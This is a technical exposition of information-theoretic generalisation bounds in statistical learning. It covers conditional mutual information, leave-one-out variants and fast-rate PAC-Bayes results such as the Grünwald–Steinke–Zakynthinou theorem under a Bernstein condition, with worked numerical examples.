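The CMI is at most n ln 2, because n fair coin flips contain n ln 2 nats and an output cannot reveal more about the flips than they contain. For n = 60,000, this limit is 41,589 nats. A learner reaches it if its output reveals the whole training set. A learner that ignores its data has a CMI of zero, and one that reveals k of its examples and nothing about the rest has a CMI of k ln 2.

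Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues also proved that

I(S;h) = I(Z̃;h) + CMI

so the CMI is at most the ordinary mutual information. The term I(Z̃;h) is what the output reveals about the 2n candidates as a group, and in the Gaussian example this is the infinite part.

Like I(S;h), the CMI is an average KL divergence under the best prior. For the CMI, however, this prior may depend on the supersample, but not on the coin flips. A deterministic learner has at most 2ⁿ possible outputs for a given supersample, so the prior can give each one positive probability. This keeps the divergence finite without noise in the weights. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, use such priors to prove the faster bounds of the next section.

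### Proof of the square-root bound

For a loss between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou proved that

E[R(h) − R̂(h)] ≤ √( 2·CMI / n )

The first step writes the gap in terms of the coins. Let Uᵢ = +1 if the coin sends the first member of pair i to training and −1 if it sends the second. Let dᵢ(h) be the loss of h on the second member minus its loss on the first. Then Uᵢdᵢ(h) is always the ghost loss minus the training loss. The average over pairs is

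G(h,U) = (1/n) Σ Uᵢdᵢ(h)

The learner never received the ghost examples, so the expected ghost loss is the population risk, and the expected value of G is the expected gap.

Next, fix a supersample and compare the real pair (h,U) with a decoupled pair (h,U′), where U′ is a fresh set of flips that had no influence on h. The KL divergence between the distributions of these two pairs is, by definition, the mutual information between h and U for this supersample. The change of measure from the PAC-Bayes proof, with f = tG for some t > 0, gives

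t·E[G(h,U)] ≤ I(h;U | Z̃ = z̃) + ln E[ exp(t·G(h,U′)) ]

where z̃ is the fixed supersample.

The last term is easy to control because the fresh flips are independent of h. Each U′ᵢdᵢ(h)/n equals +dᵢ(h)/n or −dᵢ(h)/n with equal probability, and dᵢ(h) lies between −1 and 1. The average of exp(±t·dᵢ(h)/n) is therefore at most exp(t²/(2n²)). The flips are independent of one another, so the n factors multiply to at most exp(t²/(2n)). Averaging over supersamples and dividing by t gives

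E[R(h) − R̂(h)] ≤ CMI/t + t/(2n)

and the best choice, t = √(2n·CMI), turns the right-hand side into √(2·CMI/n).

Suppose the CMI is 600 nats and n = 60,000. The bound is √(1,200/60,000) ≈ 0.14, so the average gap is at most about 14 percentage points. The bound is below 100% only if the CMI is below n/2, which is 30,000 nats here. The CMI can be as large as n ln 2, which gives a bound of 118%.

The CMI bound has a larger constant than the mutual information bound, with 2/n under the root instead of 1/(2n). The difference between two losses has twice the range of a single loss, and this doubles the bound. So although the CMI never exceeds I(S;h), the CMI bound is smaller only if the CMI is less than a quarter of I(S;h). Steinke and Zakynthinou quote the mutual information bound as √(2I/n), as do Grünwald and colleagues, and the CMI bound is never larger than that version. But Xu and Raginsky's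 theorem gives √(2σ²I/n), where σ measures the spread of the loss. A loss between 0 and 1 has σ = 1/2, so the bound is √(I/(2n)), half as large.

### Averages and single samples

The theorem bounds an average over samples. Steinke and Zakynthinou also bound the average squared gap by (3·CMI + 2)/n, and Markov's inequality turns this into a bound for a single sample. That bound is weak. With a CMI of 600 nats and 60,000 examples, it shows only that a gap of 78 percentage points or more has probability at most 5%.

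The CMI alone cannot give a much better bound for individual runs. Consider a learner that outputs a fixed predictor in 99% of runs and memorises its training set in the other 1%. Its CMI is only about 1% of the maximum, but it overfits completely when it memorises. The CMI also depends on the unknown distribution D, so a practitioner with one sample cannot compute it exactly. It helps explain why a learner generalises on average, but it does not certify that a particular network generalises.

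### The threshold classifier

Threshold classifiers on the real line are a simple example of how CMI differs from ordinary mutual information. The classifier with threshold t labels x as 1 if x ≥ t and 0 otherwise. Suppose that some threshold labels all the data correctly. The learner uses the smallest training example with label 1 as its threshold, so it makes no training errors. If the inputs are continuous, I(S;h) is infinite, because the learner outputs one of the training inputs to full precision.

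Given the supersample, the threshold must be one of its 2n inputs, unless the learner finds no positive example and answers 0 everywhere. That can happen only if some of the 2n examples are negative, and a negative example can't be the threshold, so there are at most 2n possible outputs. The information in an output is at most the logarithm of the number of values it can take, so CMI ≤ ln(2n). For n = 60,000 this is 11.7 nats, and the bound on the average gap is √(2 × 11.7/60,000) ≈ 2.0%.

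Counting the possible outputs gives a loose bound because some outputs are more likely than others. The smallest positive example in the supersample has a 50% chance of being in the training sample, and if it is, it is the output. If not, the next smallest has at least a 50% chance of being the output, and so on. Steinke and Zakynthinou use this to show that the CMI is below 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.4 nats for every n, which lowers the bound to 0.68%.

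The true average error is far smaller than the bound. The learner gets a fresh example wrong only if that example is the smallest positive one among itself and the n training examples. By symmetry, this has probability at most 1/(n + 1), or 0.0017%. The bound is about 400 times larger because it shrinks like 1/√n even though the learner makes no training errors.

CMI depends on the learning algorithm, so a simple hypothesis class does not guarantee that it is small. For example, any threshold between the largest negative and the smallest positive training example fits the data perfectly, so a learner could choose one whose later digits encode the entire training set. Its CMI would be close to n ln 2, although its predictions would be about as good as those of an ordinary threshold learner. Versions of CMI based only on the losses do not count the information in these digits. A later section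 gives measurements of these versions on trained networks.

### Compression schemes, VC classes and private learners

The counting argument extends to any learner with a compression scheme of size k, meaning that its output depends on only k of its training examples. Given the supersample, there are at most (2n)ᵏ ways to choose these examples, so CMI ≤ k ln(2n). For n = 60,000, a scheme of size 51 gives a bound of about 600 nats.

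For a class of VC dimension d, Steinke and Zakynthinou construct an empirical risk minimiser with CMI ≤ d ln n + 2. It puts all classifiers in a fixed order and returns the first one with the lowest training loss. If it returns h, it would return h again when trained on the whole supersample relabelled by h. Each possible output therefore corresponds to a different labelling of the 2n points. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label 2n points in at most e²nᵈ ways, so the CMI is at most the logarithm of this number, d ln n + 2.

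Private learners also have a low CMI. A learner is ε-differentially private if replacing one training example changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε. Its CMI is at most ε²n/2, so the bound on the average gap is ε, however large the sample. A related condition, total variation (TV) stability, requires that the replacement change the probability by at most δ, and gives CMI ≤ δn. This bound has no counterpart for ordinary mutual information. For example, a learner that outputs one of its training examples at random is TV-stable with δ = 1/n, so its CMI is at most 1 nat, but for continuous data its ordinary mutual information is infinite.

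| Learner | CMI at most | Value at n = 60,000 | Bound on average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, exact calculation | 2 ln 2 | 1.4 nats | 0.68% |
| Threshold, counting outputs | ln(2n) | 11.7 nats | 2.0% |
| Empirical risk minimiser, VC dimension d = 10 | d ln n + 2 | 112 nats | 6.1% |
| Differentially private, ε = 0.1 | ε²n/2 | 300 nats | 10% |
| TV-stable, δ = 0.005 | δn | 300 nats | 10% |
| Compression scheme, k = 50 | k ln(2n) | 585 nats | 14% |
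| Reveals its whole training set | n ln 2 | 41,589 nats | 118% |

The results for compression schemes and VC classes contain a factor of ln n because they come from counting outputs. The classical VC bound on the gap shrinks like √(d/n), without the logarithm. At n = 60,000, the extra factor √(ln n) is about 3.3. Steinke and Zakynthinou conjectured that every VC class has a learner whose CMI is at most a constant times d and whose training loss is nearly minimal. They proved this for thresholds, where a few outputs have most of the probability.

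With favourable data, the CMI can fall as n grows. Suppose each input is a string of 20 random bits and the label is the parity of an unknown subset of them. After 40 examples, only one parity function is likely to fit, so the output reveals almost nothing about which 40 examples the learner received. For inputs of d bits, CMI ≤ 2^{d−n}(n ln 2 + 1), which is about 0.00003 nats when d = 20 and n = 40.

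The VC result gives no useful bound for the MNIST network of the first section, because d ln n is far above n ln 2, the maximum possible CMI. The network's CMI could still be small, because it depends on what SGD outputs rather than on everything the architecture could express.

### Using one example at a time

Other versions change what the output has to reveal. Bu and colleagues split the expected gap into n parts, one for each training example zᵢ, and apply the mutual information bound to each part:

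E[R(h) − R̂(h)] ≤ (1/n) Σ √( I(h;zᵢ) / 2 )

This is never worse than the original bound, because the terms I(h;zᵢ) add up to at most I(S;h). It is also finite for the Gaussian example. Each example makes up only 1/n of the average, and the randomness of the others hides it, so I(h;zᵢ) is about 1/(2n). The resulting bound shrinks like 1/√n, but the true gap shrinks like 1/n, as Wu, Manton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors*. The bound is still infinite for the threshold learner. Its output equals any given training input with positive probability, which never happens for independent continuous quantities, so every I(h;zᵢ) is infinite.

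Combining this idea with the supersample keeps every term finite. Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues bound the gap using the information that h reveals about one coin flip at a time, given the whole supersample. *Individually Conditional Individual Mutual Information Bound on Generalization Error* (2020) conditions only on the pair of examples that the coin chooses between. Both bounds are at least as tight as √(2·CMI/n).

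### Leaving out one example, or m

The standard supersample allows 2ⁿ training sets, far too many to enumerate. Two groups independently proposed a smaller one in 2022, with n + 1 examples of which the learner receives all but one, chosen at random. Rammal, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization*, emphasise that this version is easy to compute and relate it to leave-one-out cross-validation. The output can reveal at most ln(n + 1) nats about which example is missing, or 11 nats at n = 60,000. If U now denotes the position of the missing example, the bound is

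E[R(h) − R̂(h)] ≤ ((n + 1)/n) · √( I(h; U | Z̃) / 2 )

The bound does not divide the information by n under the square root, so the information must be very small. A bound of 14% requires about 0.04 nats.

The other group, Haghifam, Moran and colleagues (2022), used this supersample in *Understanding Generalization via Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information* to remove the logarithm for VC classes when some classifier in the class makes no errors. They showed that a learner without training errors has expected risk at most I(L; U | Z̃)/ln(n + 1), where L is the list of its n + 1 losses. They applied this bound to the older one-inclusion graph algorithm, which takes n labelled examples and one unlabelled input and works out which labellings of all n + 1 points the class allows. If two of these labellings agree with the training labels, the algorithm picks one at random, with suitably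 chosen probabilities.

For this algorithm, I(L; U | Z̃) is at most d(2 ln(n + 1) + 1)/(n + 1). Dividing by ln(n + 1) gives a risk bound of about 2d/(n + 1), which no learner can improve by more than a constant factor. With d = 10 and n = 60,000, the bound is 0.035%, against 6.1% in the table above. The algorithm predicts one label at a time and does not return a classifier, so the result does not settle Steinke and Zakynthinou's conjecture.

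Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, give a simple case where the leave-one-out bound is loose. The data are 0s and 1s, with a fraction p of 1s, and the learner outputs the average of its n training values under squared loss. The true generalisation gap is 2p(1 − p)/n. But anyone who knows all n + 1 values and the average of the n used for training can tell whether the left-out value is a 0 or a 1, so with p = 0.4 the leave-one-out bound stays near 58% however large n is. At n = 100, the true gap is about 0.5% and the ordinary mutual information bound is about 12%.

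Their remedy is a supersample of n + m examples, from which n go to training at random. The analysis can also divide the supersample into k equal blocks and measure the information about each block separately. Particular choices of m and k give back the earlier bounds:

| Examples left out, m | Blocks, k | Resulting bound for a loss in [0,1] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Leave-one-out: ((n + 1)/n) · √( I(h;U∣Z̃)/2 ) |
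| n | n | One pair at a time: (1/n) Σ √( 2·I(h;Uᵢ∣pair i) ) |
| m → ∞ | n | Individual examples: (1/n) Σ √( I(h;zᵢ)/2 ) |
| m → ∞ | 1 | Mutual information: √( I(S;h)/(2n) ) |

The limits in the last two rows hold when the set of possible predictors is finite. As m grows, the training examples become a tiny fraction of the larger sample they are chosen from. An observer who sees that sample then learns little beyond the distribution D, so recognising the training examples in it takes as much information as reconstructing them. Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues had found the same limit in 2020 by choosing each training example from a growing group instead of a pair.

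Lu and colleagues describe finding the best m and k as intractable in general, and the examples here need opposite choices. For the average of 0s and 1s, the bound improves as m grows. For the threshold learner, the information grows without limit, roughly like ln(m/n) once m is much larger than n.

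## Fast rates: the theorem of Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou

The square-root CMI bound for the threshold learner shrinks like 1/√n, although the learner's true error shrinks like 1/n. There are two known ways to prove the faster rate from CMI. One puts a multiple of the training loss on the right-hand side of the bound. The other compares the learned predictor with the best predictor in its class, and led to the theorem that Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou proved in 2021.

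### Why training error slows the rate

Most PAC-Bayes bounds, as Grünwald and colleagues observe, can take a common form after some loosening. For the binary KL bound this is

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( 2R̂(Q)·K/n ) + 2K/n,  where K = KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)

The last term shrinks at the fast rate, but the middle term shrinks more slowly because it contains the square root of the training error times the complexity. Suppose the training error is 2%, K is 6,000 nats and there are six million examples. The middle term is then 0.63 percentage points and the last term 0.20. With four times as many examples and the same K, they are 0.32 and 0.05, so the middle term becomes larger relative to the last as the data grow.

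The middle term would vanish if R̂(Q) were zero, but stochastic networks rarely reach zero training error. Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj (2019), in *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality*, point to published networks with stochastic training errors of around 3%, so the square root is multiplied by √0.03 ≈ 0.17 rather than by zero. The KL divergence of those networks also grew with n. Label noise keeps the training error above zero too, since a simple predictor cannot fit it. The square-root CMI bound has a slow rate even at zero training error, because its penalty does not depend on the training loss.

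### Paying with a multiple of the training loss

Alongside the square-root bound, Steinke and Zakynthinou proved that

E[R(h)] ≤ 2·E[R̂(h)] + 3·CMI/n

With a CMI of 600 nats and 60,000 examples, the last term is 3 percentage points, compared with 14 for the square-root term. For a learner with 2% training loss, the fast-rate bound is 7%, while the square-root bound is 16%.

Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Fast-Rate Loss Bounds via Conditional Information Measures with Applications to Neural Networks*, generalised this to

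E[R(h)] ≤ γ·E[R̂(h)] + CMI/(λn)

for any positive γ and λ with λ(γ − 1) ≥ (e^λ − 1 − λ)(1 + γ²). The choice γ = 2 and λ = 1/3 gives back the earlier bound.

The proof needs only one pair of examples at a time. Let a and b be the losses of a fixed predictor on the two members of a pair, and let a fair coin decide which one is the training example. By the inequality e^y ≤ 1 + y + (e^λ − 1 − λ)y²/λ², which holds for y ≤ λ, the average of exp(λ(ghost loss − γ·training loss)) over the coin is at most

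1 + ((a + b)/2) · [ (e^λ − 1 − λ)(1 + γ²) − λ(γ − 1) ]

The condition on γ and λ makes the bracket zero or negative, so the average is at most 1. A change of measure then gives the bound. The first part of the bracket comes from the variance, and the extra multiple of the training loss offsets it. This works because a number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so a predictor with a small loss also has a small variance. The proof of the square-root bound controlled the variance only through a parameter that shrank like 1/√n, whereas here λ stays fixed as n grows.

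Hellström and Durisi also proved two versions that hold with probability at least 1 − δ. In the PAC-Bayes version, KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) replaces the CMI, and the prior P may depend on the supersample. The single-draw version replaces KL(Q‖P) with ln(Q(h)/P(h)), as in ordinary single-draw PAC-Bayes bounds. Both limit the average loss on the n ghost examples, so bounding the population risk requires a further penalty. A later section covers the values they computed for neural networks.

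If the learner never makes a training error, the constant improves:

E[R(h)] ≤ CMI/(n ln 2)

No smaller constant is possible, because a learner that memorises its sample can have a CMI of n ln 2 and a population risk of 1. For the threshold learner, whose CMI is below 2 ln 2, the bound is 2/n, or 0.0033% at n = 60,000, which is within a factor of about two of the true error.

The same inequality gives a lower bound on how much a learner memorises when it fits noisy data perfectly. If no predictor can get below 10% error, any learner with zero training error has a CMI of at least 0.1·n ln 2, which is 4,159 nats at n = 60,000.

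The doubled training loss is a serious drawback when that loss is not small, because the bound tends to twice the training loss as n grows. With a CMI of 600 nats and 60,000 examples, the bound is tighter than the square-root bound only if the training loss is below 11%. With six million examples and the same CMI, the training loss must be below 1.4%.

### The Bernstein condition

Comparing the learned predictor with a good one avoids this problem. Suppose a rule h* mislabels 10% of examples because someone flipped their labels at random, and a learned predictor h agrees with h* on 99% of inputs. On 60,000 examples, the observed error rate of h fluctuates by about 0.13 percentage points. But the two predictors make mostly the same mistakes, so the difference between their observed error rates fluctuates by only 0.04 points.

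Let h* be a predictor with the lowest population risk in the class. The excess loss of h on an example is r(h, z) = ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(h*, z), and its average over the population is the excess risk, 𝓔(h) = R(h) − R(h*). A learning problem satisfies the (B, β)-Bernstein condition, with β between 0 and 1, if every predictor h in the class satisfies

E_z[ r(h, z)² ] ≤ B · 𝓔(h)^β

The B and β here are unrelated to the budget B and Catoni's β in the PAC-Bayes section. The Bernstein condition requires a predictor's losses on individual examples to approach those of h* as its risk approaches the minimum. The rate in the theorem is (complexity/n)^{1/(2−β)}.

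| Learning problem | β | B | Exponent 1/(2−β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, each label flipped with probability p < ½, true rule in the class | 1 | 1/(1 − 2p) | 1 |
| Squared loss, predictions and labels in [−½, ½], convex class | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Some predictor has zero population risk | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Label noise that rises towards 50% near the boundary between classes | between 0 and 1 | varies | between ½ and 1 |
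| Any loss between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

In the first row, if h disagrees with the true rule on a fraction q of inputs, its squared excess loss is 1 on those inputs and 0 elsewhere, so the left-hand side is q. On those inputs, h is wrong with probability 1 − p and the true rule is wrong with probability p, so the excess risk is q(1 − 2p). The ratio of the two is B = 1/(1 − 2p), which is 1.25 with 10% label noise.

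For squared loss, the excess loss is the product of h(x) − h*(x) and h(x) + h*(x) − 2y. The second factor is at most 2 in absolute value, so the squared excess loss is at most 4(h(x) − h*(x))². In a convex class, the average of (h(x) − h*(x))² is at most the excess risk, which gives B = 4. Grünwald and colleagues state this case without a condition on the class, but some condition is necessary. Suppose labels are ½ or −½ with equal probability and the class contains only the constants ¼ and −¼. The two predictors have equal risks, so the excess risk is zero, but their losses differ by ½ on every example, so no B satisfies the condition with β = 1. The networks of a fixed architecture do not form a convex class, so the condition needs a separate justification for them, such as the existence of a network in the class that matches the average label at every input.

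### Almost exchangeable priors

The theorem allows any prior that may depend on the supersample but not on the coin flips, the same condition that keeps the CMI finite. Such a prior is almost exchangeable, meaning that swapping the two members of any pair does not change it. Jean-Yves Audibert introduced the term in a 2004 thesis.

A prior that ignores the data satisfies this definition, and so does any mixture of almost exchangeable priors. The most useful example is the uniform prior over the distinct outputs that a deterministic learner could produce from the 2ⁿ possible training samples. The KL divergence is then the logarithm of the number of these outputs. For the ordered empirical risk minimiser that Steinke and Zakynthinou constructed for a class of VC dimension d, the divergence is at most d ln(2n) for every supersample, so one can compute this bound without ghost examples.

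This differs from training a prior on half of the data and computing the bound on the other half. That method lets the prior depend fully on some examples and not at all on the rest, and it leaves fewer examples for the bound.

### Statement of the theorem

Grünwald and colleagues express their result as an exponential stochastic inequality, or ESI, which they pronounce "easy". For random quantities X and Y and a number η > 0,

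X ⊴_η Y  means  E[ exp(η(X − Y)) ] ≤ 1

This statement implies that E[X] ≤ E[Y], because the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. By Markov's inequality, it also implies that X ≤ Y + ln(1/δ)/η with probability at least 1 − δ. This second bound is tighter for larger η.

Take a loss between 0 and 1, a problem that satisfies the (B, β)-Bernstein condition, any learner and any almost exchangeable prior P. Let Q be the posterior that the learner outputs, let 𝓔̂(Q) = R̂(Q) − R̂(h*) be its empirical excess risk, and let K be the average of KL(Q‖P) over the ghost examples. Theorem 1 of the 2021 paper is then

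R(Q) − R̂(Q) ⊴_η min(1, 2β)·𝓔̂(Q) + 8·[ (K + ln(⌈log₂√n⌉ + 2)) / (n·η_max) ]^{1/(2−β)} + 6η/n

for every η up to √n·η_max/24, where η_max is the smaller of 1/4 and 1/(7.21·B). The logarithm of the logarithm is negligible, at 2.3 nats for n = 60,000. The exponent applies whenever the quantity in square brackets is below 1, which is the only case in which the bound could be useful.

The first term on the right vanishes for empirical risk minimisation (ERM), because the learner's training loss is no higher than that of h*, so 𝓔̂(Q) is zero or negative. The same holds for a network that fits its training data perfectly. When β = 0, the first term vanishes for every learner and the complexity term has the square-root form.

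### The proof

The core of the proof is an inequality about a single coin flip, Lemma 1 in the paper. Fix a predictor h and a pair of examples, and let r_ghost and r_train be its excess losses on the member that the coin leaves out and on the member that it sends to training. For η up to 1/4,

r_ghost − r_train ⊴_η 3.61·η·r_ghost²

The left-hand side is x or −x with equal probability, where x is the difference between the two excess losses. Earlier proofs bounded the average of e^{ηx} and e^{−ηx} by exp(η²x²/2). This leaves a penalty of ηx²/2, which is at most η(r_ghost² + r_train²). The lemma replaces this sum of squares with a multiple of r_ghost² alone, using an inequality of Mhammedi and colleagues described below. The constant 3.61 holds for every η up to 1/4, and it can be lowered towards 2 as η approaches zero.

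This matters because the learner trained on only one of the two examples. The average of r_ghost² over fresh ghost examples is the left-hand side of the Bernstein condition. The training square has no such simple average, because h depends on the training example. If the bound contains that square, η must be as small as 1/√n to make the penalty negligible, and such a small η gives the slow rate.

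The next steps repeat the PAC-Bayes argument. The coins are independent, so the inequalities for the n pairs add up. The supersample is still fixed at this point and only the coins are random, which is why the prior may depend on the supersample. The change of measure moves from a fixed h to the posterior Q at a cost of KL(Q‖P)/η. Averaging over the ghost examples and dividing by n then gives

𝓔(Q) − 𝓔̂(Q) ⊴_{nη} 3.61·η·E_{h∼Q} E_z[ r(h, z)² ] + K/(nη)

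With β = 1, the Bernstein condition limits the squared term to 3.61·ηB·𝓔(Q). If η is at most 1/(7.21·B), this is at most half of 𝓔(Q), which moves to the left-hand side:

½·𝓔(Q) ≤ 𝓔̂(Q) + K/(nη)

in expectation. The parameter η depends only on B, so the last term shrinks like K/n.

With a smaller β, the squared term leaves a remainder of (η/η_max)^{1/(1−β)} after the same absorption. The best η balances this remainder against K/(nη). It is of order (K/n)^{(1−β)/(2−β)}, which makes both terms of order (K/n)^{1/(2−β)}. Since K depends on the data, the proof takes η from a short grid of values, which produces the logarithm of a logarithm.

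One step remains, because the theorem concerns the generalisation gap and not the excess risk. The two are related by

R(Q) − R̂(Q) = 𝓔(Q) − 𝓔̂(Q) + ( R(h*) − R̂(h*) )

The bracket is the sampling error of one predictor that does not depend on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality controls it, with no complexity term.

### The bound in terms of CMI

To get an average over samples, let η go to zero, which removes the remainder 6η/n. Then choose as prior the average of the learner's output over all 2ⁿ ways the coins could fall. This prior is almost exchangeable, and it reduces the average of K to the CMI. A direct proof also saves the grid and half of the constant, so that

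E[R(h) − R̂(h)] ≤ min(1, 2β)·E[𝓔̂(h)] + 4·( CMI / (n·η_max) )^{1/(2−β)}

Suppose now that 10% of the labels in the threshold classifier example are flipped. An empirical risk minimiser that picks the smallest optimal threshold still has a CMI of at most ln(2n), so the square-root bound on its average gap is still 2.0%. The bound with doubled training loss is not useful here, because it allows a risk of about 20% when the best possible is 10%. With B = 1.25, the CMI corollary gives 0.70%. This bound shrinks like (ln n)/n, so its advantage over the square-root bound grows with n.

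### The central limit theorem

In general, a high-probability bound on the generalisation gap cannot shrink faster than 1/√n, even when nothing is learned. Suppose the class contains a single predictor, with 10% error, so the complexity is zero. By the central limit theorem, its observed error on 60,000 examples still typically differs from 10% by about 0.12 percentage points, and this difference shrinks only like 1/√n as n grows.

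The bound in expectation does not conflict with the central limit theorem, because the fluctuations above and below 10% cancel. In the high-probability version, η is at most of order √n, so the term ln(1/δ)/η is at least of order 1/√n, which allows for the fluctuation that the central limit theorem implies. The gain is that the complexity K does not multiply this term. An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound multiplies the 1/√n term by √K, and K usually grows with n. At K = 6,000 nats, √K is about 77.

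Under a Bernstein condition, even a high-probability bound on excess risk can shrink faster than 1/√n, because subtracting the loss of h* on the same examples cancels its sampling error.

### What the constants cost

Suppose a learner minimises squared loss, so β = 1 and B = 4, with n = 60,000 and a complexity of 600 nats. Then η_max is 0.0347, and the complexity term of Theorem 1 is 8 × 0.01/0.0347 ≈ 2.3. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, whereas the square-root bound gives 0.14.

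| Bound | Complexity term at n = 60,000 | Sample size at which it overtakes the square-root bound |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root CMI bound | 0.14 | – |
| Theorem 1, B = 4 | 2.3 | 16 million |
| CMI corollary, B = 4 | 1.15 | 4 million |
| CMI corollary, B = 1.25 | 0.36 | 390,000 |

The last column assumes that the complexity stays at 600 nats. The CMI corollary, like the square-root bound, is a statement about averages, so four million is the fairer figure for squared loss.

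The bound is loose partly because Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou simplified the constants. The factor 4 in the corollary holds for every β, but their intermediate inequality gives 2 when β = 1. The constant 3.61 in Lemma 1 holds for every η up to 1/4, but 2.2 is enough at the η needed here. With both changes the complexity term is 0.35, and the bound becomes smaller than the square-root bound at about 380,000 examples.

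The high-probability version is looser still. Its confidence term is 24·ln(1/δ)/(√n·η_max), which is about 8.5 at δ = 0.05 and n = 60,000, even with zero complexity. The term falls below 1 only when n exceeds 4.3 million, and below one percentage point only when n exceeds 43 billion. For h* alone, Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.5 percentage points at n = 60,000. The 1/√n rate is unavoidable, but the constant is an artefact of the proof.

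The theorem is therefore evidence about how the generalisation gap scales with n, but it does not provide certificates for networks. It is most useful for very low-complexity learners, such as the noisy threshold learner, because a bound proportional to K/n improves most on one proportional to √(K/n) when K/n is small.

### Bounded losses and unknown β

Theorem 1 requires a bounded loss, and Lemma 1 fails without this condition. Suppose the excess loss is 0 on one member of a pair and below −(ln 2)/η on the other. If the coin puts the second member in the training set, the exponential in the ESI is more than 2, so its average over the coin is more than 1, which violates the ESI. Grünwald and colleagues leave open whether a similar bound holds for unbounded losses with Gaussian-like tails.

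One cannot compute the bound for most classification problems, because it depends on β and B, which are properties of the unknown data distribution, and on the empirical excess risk, which involves the unknown h*. Squared loss with ERM is an exception, because β and B are known and the excess-risk term drops out. The paper has a similar result for Gibbs posteriors whose prior comes from a compression scheme of size k. In that bound, one may replace the complexity of the Gibbs posterior with that of any other learner plus a term of order k ln n.

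### Replacing the best predictor with an estimate

Mhammedi and colleagues had already found a fast-rate PAC-Bayes bound that one can compute from data. Their main tool is the un-expected Bernstein inequality. If X is at most b, then for 0 < η < 1/b,

E[X] − X ⊴_η c·X²,  with c = (−ln(1 − ηb) − ηb)/(ηb²)

The right-hand side of the standard Bernstein inequality contains E[X²], which depends on the unknown distribution. The un-expected Bernstein inequality uses the observed X² instead, hence its name.

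To apply it, they split the sample into halves and train a reference predictor on each. On every example, they compare the posterior's loss with that of the reference predictor trained on the other half. Up to constants and logarithms, their bound is

R(Q) − R̂(Q) ≤ √(V·K₂/n) + K₂/n + √(V′/n)

V is the average squared difference between the two losses, V′ is the average squared loss of the reference predictors, and K₂ is the sum of the KL divergences from Q to the posteriors that the learner outputs on each half. In effect, the reference predictors stand in for h*. V can be close to zero even when the error rate is high, if the learner makes similar mistakes when it trains on half the data. Under a Bernstein condition, V shrinks at the right rate even if β is unknown. The last term is the fluctuation that the central limit theorem makes unavoidable, and it too does not depend on complexity.

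They tested the bound with logistic regression on eight public datasets and compared it with Maurer's binary KL bound. Theirs was tighter on the six larger datasets. On the largest, Adult, with 24,130 training examples and a test error of 16.8%, their bound was 19.5% and Maurer's was 23.4%. On Mushroom, with 6,500 examples and a test error of 0.2%, theirs was 1.8% and Maurer's was 5.5%. On the smallest, Haberman, with 244 examples, theirs was 52.1% and Maurer's was 41.1%, because the predictors trained on each half of so small a dataset were unstable.

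The comparison does not isolate the effect of V, because the new bound used priors trained on half the data and Maurer's used a fixed Gaussian. The same paper shows that a prior trained on each half can also improve Maurer's bound substantially.

In theory, the 2021 theorem is stronger than the corresponding analysis by Mhammedi and colleagues in two ways. Its priors may depend on the supersample, and the only excess risk on its right-hand side is the one on the training sample, which ERM makes zero or negative. Their analysis leaves three population excess risks on the right-hand side, one for the posterior and one for each of the two reference predictors.

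### Flat posteriors

Yang, Sun and Roy (2019), in *Fast-rate PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds via Shifted Rademacher Processes*, derived fast rates from Rademacher processes instead. A Rademacher process multiplies the loss on each example by a random sign, +1 or −1, and measures how strongly the losses of some predictor in the class can correlate with the signs. The usual analysis gives a slow rate. Yang, Sun and Roy shift the signs to have a slightly negative mean, which adds a penalty proportional to the training loss. This penalty offsets the variance, as in the CMI bound with a multiple of the training loss. The result matches Catoni's fast-rate bound up to constants, including a factor above 1 on the training loss.

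They then replaced the extra multiple of the training loss by a measure of how much the predictors drawn from Q disagree. For error rates and a constant a between 0 and 1, this flatness term is

F = R̂(Q) − (1 − a²) · (1/n) Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the probability that a predictor drawn from Q mislabels training example i. If all of the predictors make the same mistakes, every pᵢ is 0 or 1 and F is only a²R̂(Q). A posterior around a flat minimum comes close to this. The bound is

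R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + c·F + (4/(Cn))·( 3·KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + 5 ),  with C = 2a⁴c/(1 + 16a²c)

Every term in the bound is computable, and no Bernstein condition is needed. The constants are again large. C is always below 1/8, so the complexity term exceeds 96·KL(Q‖P)/n, which is 96 percentage points when the KL divergence is 600 nats and n is 60,000. Grünwald and colleagues note that the flatness term can be large even when a Bernstein condition holds with β = 1, and that Yang and colleagues' bound may be tighter in other cases.

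### Excess loss without a supersample

Excess loss also corrects the rate of the bound of Bu and colleagues in the Gaussian example. That bound shrank more slowly than the true gap because the variance factor of the loss, which measures its spread, does not shrink as n grows. Wu and colleagues used the variance factor of the excess loss instead. When n is large, the learned mean is close to the true mean, so their squared errors nearly cancel and this factor is 8/n. The bound becomes 2.83/(n − 1), about 40% above the true gap of 2/n.

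They also explain why excess loss is the right quantity. The change of measure gives an inequality that becomes an equality for some function f. In the Gaussian example, this optimal f is a multiple of the excess loss plus a correction that vanishes as n grows. Using the raw loss as f leaves the inequality far from tight. Theorem 1 requires a bounded loss, but their argument does not. For other problems they assume a "central condition", which controls exponential averages of the excess loss, and the mutual information I(h;zᵢ) then determines the rate directly.

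Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, extended the supersample to data that arrive one at a time and may depend on what the learner did before. In each round, a new coin flip decides which of two possible observations the learner sees. Under a Bernstein condition with β = 1, their bound on the excess risk is proportional to the total information that each round's excess loss gives about that round's coin flip. With B = 4, losses between 0 and 1, and an excess risk on the observed data that is not positive, the best choice of their free parameter multiplies the information per example by about 33, compared with 115 in the 2021 CMI corollary.

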